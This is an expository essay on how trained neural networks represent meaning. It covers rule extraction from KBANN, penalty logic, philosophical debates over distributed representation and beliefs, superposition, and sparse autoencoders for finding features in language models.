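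On the training examples, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for the gene boundaries. But when the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time, so they are a poor guide to its mistakes. On the boundary task, the rules made slightly fewer errors than the network on new examples, probably because deleting weak connections removed the effects of chance patterns in the training data. This extra accuracy is useful to a biologist, but the rules don't describe the network where their answers differ from its own.

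Because nobody knew the correct rules for the DNA tasks, Towell and Shavlik also used the MONK's problems, puzzles about 432 imaginary figures with six features. In one puzzle, a figure belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In another, it belongs if exactly two of six statements about it are true. They gave KBANN deliberately faulty rules, trained it and extracted rules from the trained network. For the shape-and-jacket puzzle, MofN recovered the correct rules after four of five kinds of fault and added some useless conditions after the other. For the "exactly two" puzzle, the network failed to learn even its training data after 7 of 15 kinds of fault. Whenever MofN's rules classified all 432 figures correctly, they were the right rules.

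### Rules with penalties

KBANN's rules run in one direction, from conditions to conclusion. In a symmetric network, such as the Boltzmann machine, the weight between two units is the same in both directions, so the network has no fixed order of steps. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, described such networks with penalty logic. Each sentence in penalty logic has a numerical penalty for violating it. The preferred states are those with the lowest total penalty, so the sentences may conflict.

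Take three sentences: "birds fly" with a penalty of 2, "penguins do not fly" with a penalty of 5, and "penguins are birds" with a penalty of 10. Let B, F and P be 1 if an animal is a bird, flies or is a penguin, and 0 otherwise. An animal violates "birds fly" if B is 1 and F is 0, so the penalty is 2B(1 − F). The other two penalties are 5PF and 10P(1 − B), and the total is

2B + 10P − 2BF − 10PB + 5PF

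A symmetric network's energy is minus the sum of each weight times the two activations it connects, minus the sum of each bias times its unit's activation. Matching the terms gives a weight of +2 between "bird" and "flies", +10 between "penguin" and "bird", and −5 between "penguin" and "flies". The biases are −2 for "bird", −10 for "penguin" and 0 for "flies". With "penguin" held at 1, four states remain:

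| Bird | Flies | Violated sentences | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | penguins are birds | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | penguins are birds, penguins do not fly | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | birds fly | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | penguins do not fly | 5 |

The lowest-energy state represents a bird that doesn't fly, with a penalty of 2. If we hold only "bird" at 1, the lowest-energy state represents a bird that flies and is not a penguin, with a penalty of 0. The default conclusion is therefore that a bird flies, and it no longer holds when we add that the bird is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

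These penalties also connect rules with evidence. In a Boltzmann machine at a temperature of 1, a state whose penalty is 3 lower than another's is e³, or about 20, times as likely. So if a penguin is a bird, it is about 20 times as likely not to fly as to fly.

In *Representation and Learning of Propositional Knowledge in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (1991), Pinkas proves that penalty logic and symmetric networks are equivalent and gives efficient methods for translating either into the other. Every symmetric network is therefore equivalent to a set of logical sentences with penalties. This is the strongest result for the view that weights are rules, because it covers trained networks as well as those built from rules.

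But the equivalence is between the whole network and the whole set of sentences, not between each weight and one rule. The weight between "bird" and "flies" would still be +2 if the sentence were "whatever flies is a bird". Only the biases would change, with the −2 moving from "bird" to "flies".

Rules with three or more statements cause a further complication. The penalty for violating "flies if bird and not penguin" is B(1 − P)(1 − F), which includes the product BPF, and a weight connects only two units. Pinkas, in *Symmetric Neural Networks and Propositional Logic Satisfiability*, shows that extra hidden units can replace such products. One solution uses a hidden unit H and the energy

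B − BP + H − HB + HP − HF

If H takes whichever value gives the lower energy, that energy is 1 for a bird that is neither a penguin nor flying, and 0 in every other case, as the rule requires. But this network has a weight of +1 between "bird" and "penguin". Read by itself, that weight would seem to mean that birds tend to be penguins, which is not part of the rule.

Researchers still use this approach. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes Logical Boltzmann Machines, which search for truth values that satisfy a formula by looking for low-energy states. For one class of formulas, the machines found all the solutions after trying a very small percentage of the possible assignments.

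### When a network encodes a set of rules

KBANN connects networks with logic through the steps of a calculation, while penalty logic uses low-energy states. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a definition that covers both. It begins with an interpretation map, which assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network. An interpretation makes every statement of the logic either true or false. Usually each visible unit stands for one statement. A state then maps to all the interpretations that agree with the values of its visible units, since it leaves open the truth of statements that have no unit.

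Next, one runs the network, collects the states that it settles into or keeps returning to, and combines the interpretations of these states, usually by taking either all of them or only those that the states share. The network is a "neural model" of a set of rules if the combined set is not empty and every interpretation in it makes the rules true. A neural model is also a "semantic encoding" if a statement follows from the rules exactly when it is true in all the network's interpretations.

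One of their examples has the rules "C if A" and "C if B" and the fact A. Units for A and B feed a hidden unit, which feeds a unit for C. All the weights are 1, the bias of A is 1, and the other biases are −1. A unit turns on if its weighted inputs plus its bias total at least zero. If the network starts with only B and C on, the first update turns A and the hidden unit on and B and C off. The second update turns C back on, and nothing changes after that. In the final state, A and C are true and B is false.

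All three rules are true in the network's final state, so the network is a neural model of them. In ordinary logic, the rules leave open whether B is true, but the network always makes B false, so it is not a semantic encoding of the rules. Logic programming treats anything the rules can't establish as false, which makes B false and the network a semantic encoding. Whether these weights encode these rules therefore depends on the logic as well as on the network.

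The definition also covers networks that never settle into one state. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes a network with two units, A and B, that ends up alternating between both on and both off. If we combine all the interpretations of those two states, the network encodes "A if and only if B", although neither state does so alone.

Hidden units get no interpretation in this framework, because two states that differ only in their hidden units must map to the same interpretations. The definition therefore specifies what the network as a whole encodes, but not what its internal parts mean. The map also needs some restriction, because otherwise any set of rules can be trivially mapped onto a network.

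d'Avila Garcez and Odense distinguish several ways for a network to come to encode logic. In a strong encoding, someone chooses the units and weights to fit the rules, as in KBANN. An equivalence holds for a whole class of networks whatever their weights, as with symmetric networks and penalty logic. They cite similar results for transformers, which correspond to first-order logic (a logic with variables) extended by statements about majorities.

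In a soft encoding, the rules are part of the error that training reduces. Suppose a network gives a picture a 0.9 probability of showing a penguin and a 0.6 probability of showing something that flies. If we treat the two as independent, the probability of violating "penguins do not fly" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the probability of satisfying it is 0.46. Training can add −ln 0.46 = 0.78 to the error, which pushes the network to lower one probability or the other. Nobody chooses a weight to represent the rule, and the network may come to satisfy it in an unintended way, for example by never recognising a penguin.

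### Trained networks without ready-made names

Some researchers apply the rule view to networks that were trained rather than built from rules. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics for a deep neural network model* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2021) interprets each connection as a weighted conditional about what is typical. For the "flies" unit with weights of 4 and −4, the conditionals are "things that fly are typically birds", with weight 4, and "things that fly are typically penguins", with weight −4. Satisfying a positively weighted conditional makes an animal more typical of things that fly, and satisfying a negatively weighted one makes it less typical. Giordano and colleagues have since used this approach to check properties of networks trained on the MONK's problems.

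Every weight can be read this way, including those into hidden units. But as with the evidence view, we still don't know what a hidden unit stands for, because its concept is just "whatever makes this unit active". The conditionals are still useful for checking whether a statement about the named inputs and outputs holds throughout the network.

Rychlik (2018), in *Deductron*, built a small recurrent network whose middle layer performs logical inferences, and found that training can also produce weights that match no simple formula. If a unit's inputs are all on or off and it has a fixed threshold, some formula always describes it, because one can list every combination that turns it on. Whether that formula is simple depends on which logical operations it can use. For example, the MONK's problem in which exactly two of six statements must be true takes 15 rules of six conditions each when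 written with only "and", "or" and "not". With M-of-N conditions, which test whether at least M of N statements are true, it takes one rule, which requires that at least two of the six statements are true and not at least three.

When the hidden units have no names, one can still look for rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano tried this in 1988 on a network for medical diagnosis. Even though Saito and Nakano limited each rule to four conditions, they extracted more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. MofN avoids such lists only because KBANN's hidden units have names from the start, and Towell and Shavlik accept that their method works only if the network is comprehensible before training.

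Even those names can become wrong if the original rules lack a concept that the task requires, because training may adapt an existing unit to represent it. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings of units usually stayed stable in their networks, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that further training can make inserted rules disappear, and that there is no mathematical guarantee that even useful ones survive.

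Towell and Shavlik describe a possible safeguard, a penalty for moving weights away from their initial values, but did not use it in their reported experiments. For a weight that has changed by d, the penalty is proportional to d²/(1 + d²). This expression is 0.5 for a change from 4 to 3 and 0.94 for a change from 4 to 0, so the penalty for deleting a condition completely is less than twice the penalty for weakening it by a quarter. This discourages many small changes but still lets training discard a rule that the examples contradict.

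## The view that only whole patterns have meaning

Holists argue that when a network learns its weights from training, a single hidden unit or weight seldom stands for anything we have a word for. They think meaning belongs to the pattern of activation across a whole layer, or to all the weights taken together. KBANN, whose hidden units have names because someone wrote rules for them before training, is unusual on this view.

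Smolensky gave this view its best-known formulation. The concepts that people consciously use to describe a task, such as "penguin" and "flies", make up what he calls the conceptual level. Traditional AI programs have a symbol for each of these concepts. In the networks Smolensky discusses, many "subsymbols" do the work of one symbol, and each subsymbol is the activity of a single unit. A subsymbol corresponds to a fine-grained feature of the subject matter, at a subconceptual level below the concepts we use. Subsymbols take part only in arithmetic. Where a traditional program might fetch a fact from memory in one step, the network carries out many small numerical operations, and no single operation fetches the fact.

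Smolensky still thinks rules can approximately describe a network's behaviour at the conceptual level, because a network that satisfies many soft constraints at once can behave almost as if it followed hard rules. But its behaviour will typically deviate from those rules, and a precise account has to describe the units and weights, which don't correspond to concepts we have words for.

### The family-tree network

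Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape, so each English person has an Italian counterpart. With 12 relationships, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, the trees yield 104 facts. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to turn on the output unit for everyone who fits. For example, "Colin" and "aunt" should turn on two units, because Colin has two aunts.

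The network had 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships. The 24 fed one group of six hidden units, and the 12 fed another group of six. Both groups fed a central layer of 12 units, which fed six more, which fed the 24 output units. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input made every pair of people equally similar. But six hidden units were too few for each person to have one, so the network had to represent each person as a pattern across the six.

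Hinton held out four facts and trained the network on the other 100, going through them 1,500 times. He ran the experiment twice, from different random starting weights. One network got all four held-out facts right, and the other got three. Eight tests are not many, but simple association would have given the wrong answers, because in training the person in each question had appeared with other answers and never with the right one.

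Hinton then examined the weights from the 24 people into the first group of six units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another coded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. None of these features appeared in the training facts. No unit in this group coded a person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines whether the answer is a man or a woman. One of the six units for relationships coded the sex of the answer instead.

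Most units did not encode nationality, so a person and their counterpart in the other tree had very similar patterns. Such similarity is the main advantage of distributed patterns, because it means the network can generalise to facts it was not trained on. When training changes the weights to store a fact about one person, it also changes the network's answers about people with similar patterns. The similarity had a small drawback in Hinton's tests, where the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family.

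But the network is also evidence against holism. "Italian" and "branch of the family" are concepts that people consciously use, and each had a unit largely to itself, even though each person was represented by a pattern over several units. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for its animal network, where the coding is distributed for whole animals and localist for features such as "has hooves".

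A holist can reply that Hinton named only three of the six units in this way, and that he shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights readable, so that only the useful ones stayed large. Hinton also avoided the question of whether a network really understands what "old" means. He suggested listing the people who activate a unit, and judging the unit by whether dividing people in that way helps to express the regularities. With 24 people, such a list is a complete response condition, but nobody could write one for a neuron in a language model.

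### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a much more radical conclusion from a smaller network. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they argued that if human memory works like their network, beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether human memory works that way.

"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" describes common sense as treating beliefs as separate states that have contents and cause things. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train, but Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether he relied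 on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Many older models of memory also store beliefs separately. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, so a modeller can delete one and leave the rest unchanged.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and a total of 73 weights and biases. The first eight inputs coded an animal and the other eight a feature, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 meant true and an output near 0 meant false. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "fish have legs", until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for two propositions that were not in the training set, "cats have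 legs" and "cats have scales".

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that many weights, biases and hidden units take part whenever the network answers a question, and that each of them also helps with many other questions. They conclude that no single part of the network stores the proposition "dogs have fur", so it makes no sense to ask whether that proposition played a role in a particular answer. They also argue that the networks that store this proposition have no feature in common that can be described in terms of units and weights. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a genuine psychological kind, but Ramsey and colleagues call the corresponding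 networks a "chaotically disjunctive set".

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would also differ throughout. Many of the differences between A and B may therefore not come from the extra proposition about fish eggs.

The choice of codes also matters. The table gives the codes for the features, including the one that only Network B met.

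| Feature | Code | Number of 1s | True of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 00001111 | 4 | Dogs and cats |
| Paws | 00110011 | 4 | Dogs and cats |
| Fleas | 00111111 | 6 | Dogs and cats |
| Legs | 00111100 | 4 | Dogs and cats |
| Scales | 00110000 | 2 | Fish |
| Fins | 00001100 | 2 | Fish |
| Gills | 00000011 | 2 | Fish |
| Eggs | 11001000 | 3 | Fish |

A single rule gives all the right answers, including those on the two propositions left out of training. A dog or cat has a feature if the feature's code contains at least four 1s, and a fish has it if the code contains fewer. Two hidden units are enough to apply this rule, one for "a dog or cat with a mammal's feature" and one for "a fish with a fish's feature". In such a network, no part would store "dogs have fur", yet both hidden units would have clear meanings. Network A may not have found this rule, but the example shows that a network can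 have meaningful parts without having a separate part for each proposition, because it may have learned something more general than the propositions.

### Looking for the beliefs elsewhere

Critics objected that such toy networks could never become serious models of memory, because Henry can learn where the keys are from one remark, while Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that this doesn't affect their thesis, which is only that if memory works as these networks do, there is reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

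Other critics suggested that the propositions might have separate encodings that are hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they think the critics must show that one is likely.

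Simple counting gives the critics some support. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers and only 16 answers to preserve, so there is normally a combination of small changes that shifts its answer on "dogs have fleas" and leaves the other 15 almost unchanged. If so, someone could weaken one stored proposition at a time, as in Henry's case, although the change would be spread over many weights. But this wouldn't show whether that proposition was active or idle when the network answered a different question.

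A more specific suggestion is that a belief is a pattern of activation over the hidden units. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and each proposition produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network's hidden units hold only one pattern at a time.

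A belief could then be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Dispositions last even when nothing triggers them, as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water nearby. But Ramsey and colleagues reply that the network's dispositions are not separate causes. The same weights underlie all of Network A's dispositions, so we cannot say that the one for the hotel was at work on Monday and the one for the train on Tuesday.

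This reply shows less than it seems to, because Network A never infers one proposition from others. It only labels a given proposition true or false, in a single pass, so Clouseau's two routes to the same conclusion could not arise in it however it stored its information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* reports a related objection, that feed-forward networks of this kind are too weak to explain even short-term memory. It also notes that some philosophers do not think common sense treats beliefs as brain states made of symbols, in which case a network's lack of symbols would not be evidence against the existence of beliefs.

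The experiment supports only Flusberg and McClelland's narrower point about the meaning of weights, that many associations can share the same weights. It does not show whether the patterns those weights produce have meanings.

### Meaning as position among other patterns

The activations of a layer with four units are four numbers, so they define a point in a four-dimensional space. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed state-space semantics, in which a pattern's meaning comes from the position of its point among the points for other patterns. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from networks that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in a sentence. The hidden-layer patterns for "boy" and "cat" are closer to each other than to those for "ball" and "potato", and all four are closer to one another than to those for "runs" and "ate".

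An attraction of this idea is that the similarity between two patterns can carry information about what they stand for. In a distributed code, the pattern for "horse" can be more like the pattern for "donkey" than the pattern for "teapot". If each concept had its own unit, the units would be arbitrary labels, and activating the "horse" unit would be no more like activating the "donkey" unit than activating the "teapot" unit.

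The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that different brains have different numbers of neurons with different connections. If one network has two hidden units and another has three, their patterns are points in different spaces, and it is unclear what it would mean for two such patterns to have the same position.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered by comparing distances within each network. The table gives invented activations for two networks that have learned about the same three animals.

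| | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |
| Cat | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) |
| Trout | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) |
| Distance from dog to cat | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Distance from dog to trout | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Distance from cat to trout | 0.99 | 0.93 |

We cannot compare (0.9, 0.1) directly with (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), so we compare the two lists of distances. Here the correlation between the lists is above 0.99, so the two networks arrange the animals in nearly the same way. Laakso and Cottrell found that real networks with different structures also developed strongly similar arrangements when trained on the same task. Churchland cited this result in his 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it answers their objection.

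It also weakens one of the arguments from Networks A and B. Networks with very different weights may still share the distances between their patterns, which we can state in terms of their units. We could find out whether A and B do by measuring those distances.

Fodor and Lepore also objected that a theory of meaning should say what a representation refers to, which similarity alone may not settle. Laakso and Cottrell's method does not answer this objection. In Hinton's family trees, for example, swapping every English person with their Italian counterpart leaves the relationships the same. Distances between patterns could show that two people occupy matching places in different families, but not which of them is English. To find that out, we have to look at which input unit produces which pattern. Fodor and Lepore also expect a theory of meaning to derive the truth conditions of a sentence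 from the meanings of its parts. This demand is related to the long dispute over systematicity, for which Smolensky devised his tensor products.

Francisco Calvo Garzón raised another difficulty in 2003, about how much of what a person knows goes into a concept. Two people know different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters. If everything a person knows affects the position of the pattern for "grandmother", the two patterns will have quite different neighbours, and the theory will imply that the two people have different concepts. The problem could not arise in Laakso and Cottrell's networks, because they had all learned the same task.

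### Clusters as the carriers of content

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, developed Churchland's approach by making clusters of hidden-unit patterns the units of representation. Suppose a trained network sorts pictures of animals. Each picture of a dog produces a slightly different hidden pattern, but these patterns lie close together and apart from those for cats. On Shea's view, an individual pattern matters because it falls within the cluster, and no hidden unit or exact position needs a meaning of its own.

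If clusters carry meaning, different networks can share a meaning more easily. Two networks can both have a cluster for dogs even if they differ in their number of units and in how far the dogs lie from the cats. This also eases the problem of the grandmothers, because two clusters can do the same job without having all the same neighbours. For Shea, a cluster's content depends partly on the network's inputs and outputs and on how it developed. These factors link the cluster to the world, which distances alone do not do.

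The proposal has a price. To find the clusters, an investigator has to run a sample of inputs through the network, and a different sample might show different clusters. Shea accepts that external samples have a role in identifying what does the representing, but he insists that the result must also match causal processes inside the network. He does not extend the theory to concepts of the kind that people combine freely in thought. (Researchers who study current language models have more often looked for concepts in directions of the activation space than in clusters.)

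Clusters also might not reveal the separate beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues could not find. Network A's output unit draws a single flat boundary through the space of hidden patterns, with the true propositions on one side and the false ones on the other. Training guarantees only that separation, so the network might have just two meaningful clusters, one for "true" and one for "false", rather than 16 separate beliefs.

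### Weights that resemble what they are about

Churchland and Shea both look for meaning in activations. O'Brien and Opie (2006), in *How do connectionist networks compute?*, object that activations are only the products of a network's processing, and that the weights produce them. They argue that if a network's representations are supposed to explain what it does, the weights should represent something too. William Ramsey had argued in 1997 that there was no good reason to think weights represent anything, since no single weight governs a particular step the way a rule in a conventional program often does.

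O'Brien and Opie answer that weights represent by resemblance. By this they mean that the relations among a set of weights can match relations among things in the world, not that the weights share physical properties with those things. A mercury thermometer represents temperature in the same way, because differences in the height of the column match differences in temperature.

O'Brien and Opie tested the idea on a network that Laakso and Cottrell had designed to name colours. Its input is a reflectance spectrum, which records how much light a coloured card reflects at each of 61 wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. The 61 input units feed three hidden units, which feed five output units for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. Laakso and Cottrell's trained network named over 90% of the spectra correctly. When O'Brien and Opie trained their own networks on the same data, the hidden patterns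 for each colour fell into a separate region of the three-dimensional activation space, and flat planes could divide the regions.

O'Brien and Opie trained 20 of these networks to nearly 100% accuracy and compared the weights into the hidden layer for all 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered around an average of zero, so at first the weights seemed to have nothing in common.

Part of this disagreement comes only from how the units are labelled. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the network computes the same thing, but a weight-by-weight comparison treats it as a different network. Reversing the signs of a sigmoid unit's bias and incoming weights also leaves the computation unchanged, as long as the unit's outgoing weights and the output units' biases change to compensate. Two networks can therefore have learned the same three detectors even if the correlation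 between their weights is near zero. That correlation does show that we cannot interpret a weight from its place in the list.

O'Brien and Opie then looked at what they call fan-ins, where a fan-in is the whole set of weights into one hidden unit. In this network, that is 61 numbers, one for each wavelength. They trained new networks, again with three hidden units, on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue, and plotted each fan-in as a curve. In the example they present as typical, the curve for one hidden unit had much the same shape as the average red spectrum, and the curves for the other two resembled the average green and blue spectra.

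A hidden unit's weighted sum tends to be large when the input spectrum is high at the wavelengths where the unit's weights are high. A fan-in (the set of weights into a hidden unit) that resembles the red spectrum therefore acts as a filter for red. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the resemblance both gives the weights their content and causes the network to sort colours correctly. The filter is imperfect because the sum depends on the spectrum's brightness as well as its shape. If a card reflects twice as much light at every wavelength, the sum doubles although the colour is the same.

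Training makes some resemblance between the weights and the spectra almost inevitable. Backpropagation changes the weights into a hidden unit (its fan-in) in proportion to the inputs, so each example adds or subtracts a multiple of its own spectrum. The final fan-in is the starting weights plus a weighted sum of all the training spectra. Training did not guarantee that each fan-in would match one colour instead of a mixture. The evidence for such a match is a visual comparison in a network with exactly as many hidden units as colours. The five-colour network had only three hidden units, so it could not have given each colour its own fan-in.

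Even if the resemblance account is right about the colour network, it is only partly holist. A single weight of 0.4 resembles nothing, because the match lies in the relative sizes of the 61 weights into one hidden unit. But those 61 weights together have a meaning apart from the weights into the other two units. Someone who preferred the evidence view could also interpret each weight separately, as how strongly light at that wavelength counts in favour of red.

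Both interpretations depend on knowing that the inputs are wavelengths. In a deeper network, most fan-ins consist of weights from other hidden units. Those units are unnamed, so the resemblance account has the same problem as the evidence and rule views.

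## The view that meaning lies in directions of activation space

A pattern of activation over a whole layer can be the sum of simpler patterns. Suppose a layer of three neurons has the activations (2, 1, 3) on some input. This pattern equals 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1). If (1, 0, 1) stands for French and (0, 1, 1) for legal text, the input is strongly French and somewhat legal, even though the third neuron contributes to both. A pattern like (1, 0, 1), which can be present to different degrees, is a direction in activation space. Proponents of the direction view agree with the holists that a concept usually spreads over many neurons, but they hold that the whole pattern has parts with meanings of their own.

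Early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If we take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", we get roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) take such results as evidence that features, the properties of the input that a network represents, correspond to directions. They also think directions suit a network's arithmetic, which is mostly weighted sums. A neuron can detect a direction with a single weighted sum if its input weights point in that direction.

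### Why many researchers gave up on single neurons

A single neuron is also a direction, the one in which only that neuron's activation changes. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things rather than to a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active can't tell which of the four the model is processing.

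In the residual stream, there is even less reason to expect single numbers to have meanings. If someone rotates the stream's coordinates and adjusts every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it to match, all the numbers in the stream change but the network's outputs stay the same. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings. The argument doesn't apply to an MLP layer, because a fixed function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what one neuron in that layer means.

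### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that are not all at right angles to each other. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

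To read a feature, we multiply the activation vector by the feature's direction, number by number, and add the products. If only A is active, with a value of 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the sums for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two values of −0.5 are interference, since B and C are not active. A ReLU, a fixed function that turns negative sums into zero, removes this interference.

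| Active features | Activation vector | Sums for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is perfect when one feature is active, half the right size when two are, and useless when all three are. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active on only 0.7% of inputs, and the squared error, summed over the three features, averages 0.004. If the network instead gave A and B a dimension each and always output zero for C, the error would average 0.05. But if each feature is active half the time, the overlapping directions are slightly worse than dropping C, with an average error of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

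Without the ReLU, the overlapping directions would have an average error of 0.079 even for the rare features, so dropping C would give a lower error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the two conditions for superposition as sparsity (few features are active on any one input) and tolerance of some interference. It infers that rare features are well suited to superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

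Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic. In the example, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it has no meaning of its own, although each of the three directions has one.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress made-up features into fewer dimensions and recover them. With 20 features and five dimensions, networks without a ReLU kept only the five most important features. Networks with a ReLU did the same when the features were often active, but kept more of them as they became rarer. The features' directions formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, were arranged as a pentagon.

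These experiments show that training can produce superposition, because the experimenters chose the features themselves. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, and Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The network must predict the next token from four equally likely and mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the network cannot tell the other three apart, and the average error is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If it responds to two, the error is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a single on/off neuron has no room for overlapping directions.

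In 2026 some researchers began to argue that superposition is much less common than this view assumes. Overlap may create useless weights between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a language model does represent features as overlapping directions, someone still has to find them. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, and in parallel *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few directions at a time. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, and looked most closely at an autoencoder with 4,096 features. The procedure was as follows:

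1. Run the transformer on a large amount of text and record the layer's activation vector x for each token. They used 8 billion of these vectors.
2. The encoder calculates an activation for each feature, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), where wᵢ is a set of weights, and b and cᵢ are biases.
3. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1.
4. Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), which is the squared error of the copy plus a sparsity penalty.

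The three directions above show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals A alone, but also 1.5A + 0.5B + 0.5C and 2A + B + C. The feature activations in these three versions add up to 1, 2.5 and 4, so the penalty selects the first, in which only A is active. The penalty also distorts the result slightly. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest when A's activation is 0.95 instead of 1, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Many later autoencoders have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations.

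Training produces directions without labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and infers what it responds to. The label is then tested on new text, for example by having a language model that is given only the label predict where the feature will be active. Bricken and colleagues found that such predictions were much better for features than for neurons. Their features included ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits.

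They also tested the features' effects, which were not used to train the autoencoder. A language model predicted from a feature's label whether the feature made a given token more likely, and was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for chance. Holding a feature at a high value made the transformer produce text that matched the feature's label. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random start. The typical feature had a counterpart there whose activations correlated with its own at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

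But the features accounted for only part of what the layer does. Replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 79% of its contribution to the transformer's predictions. An autoencoder with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Because it approximates the layer's computation, rather than describing the layer's state as a sparse autoencoder does, its weights describe which input directions lead to which output directions.

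### Feature splitting

The researcher chooses the number of features, and this choice affects what the features mean. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64 text, which was active on all of it. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more, a pattern they call feature splitting.

At first the researchers could not see why there were three features. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. They later found that the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. Distinguishing letters from digits helps predict the next token because the transformer's tokens group neighbouring digits together, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another.

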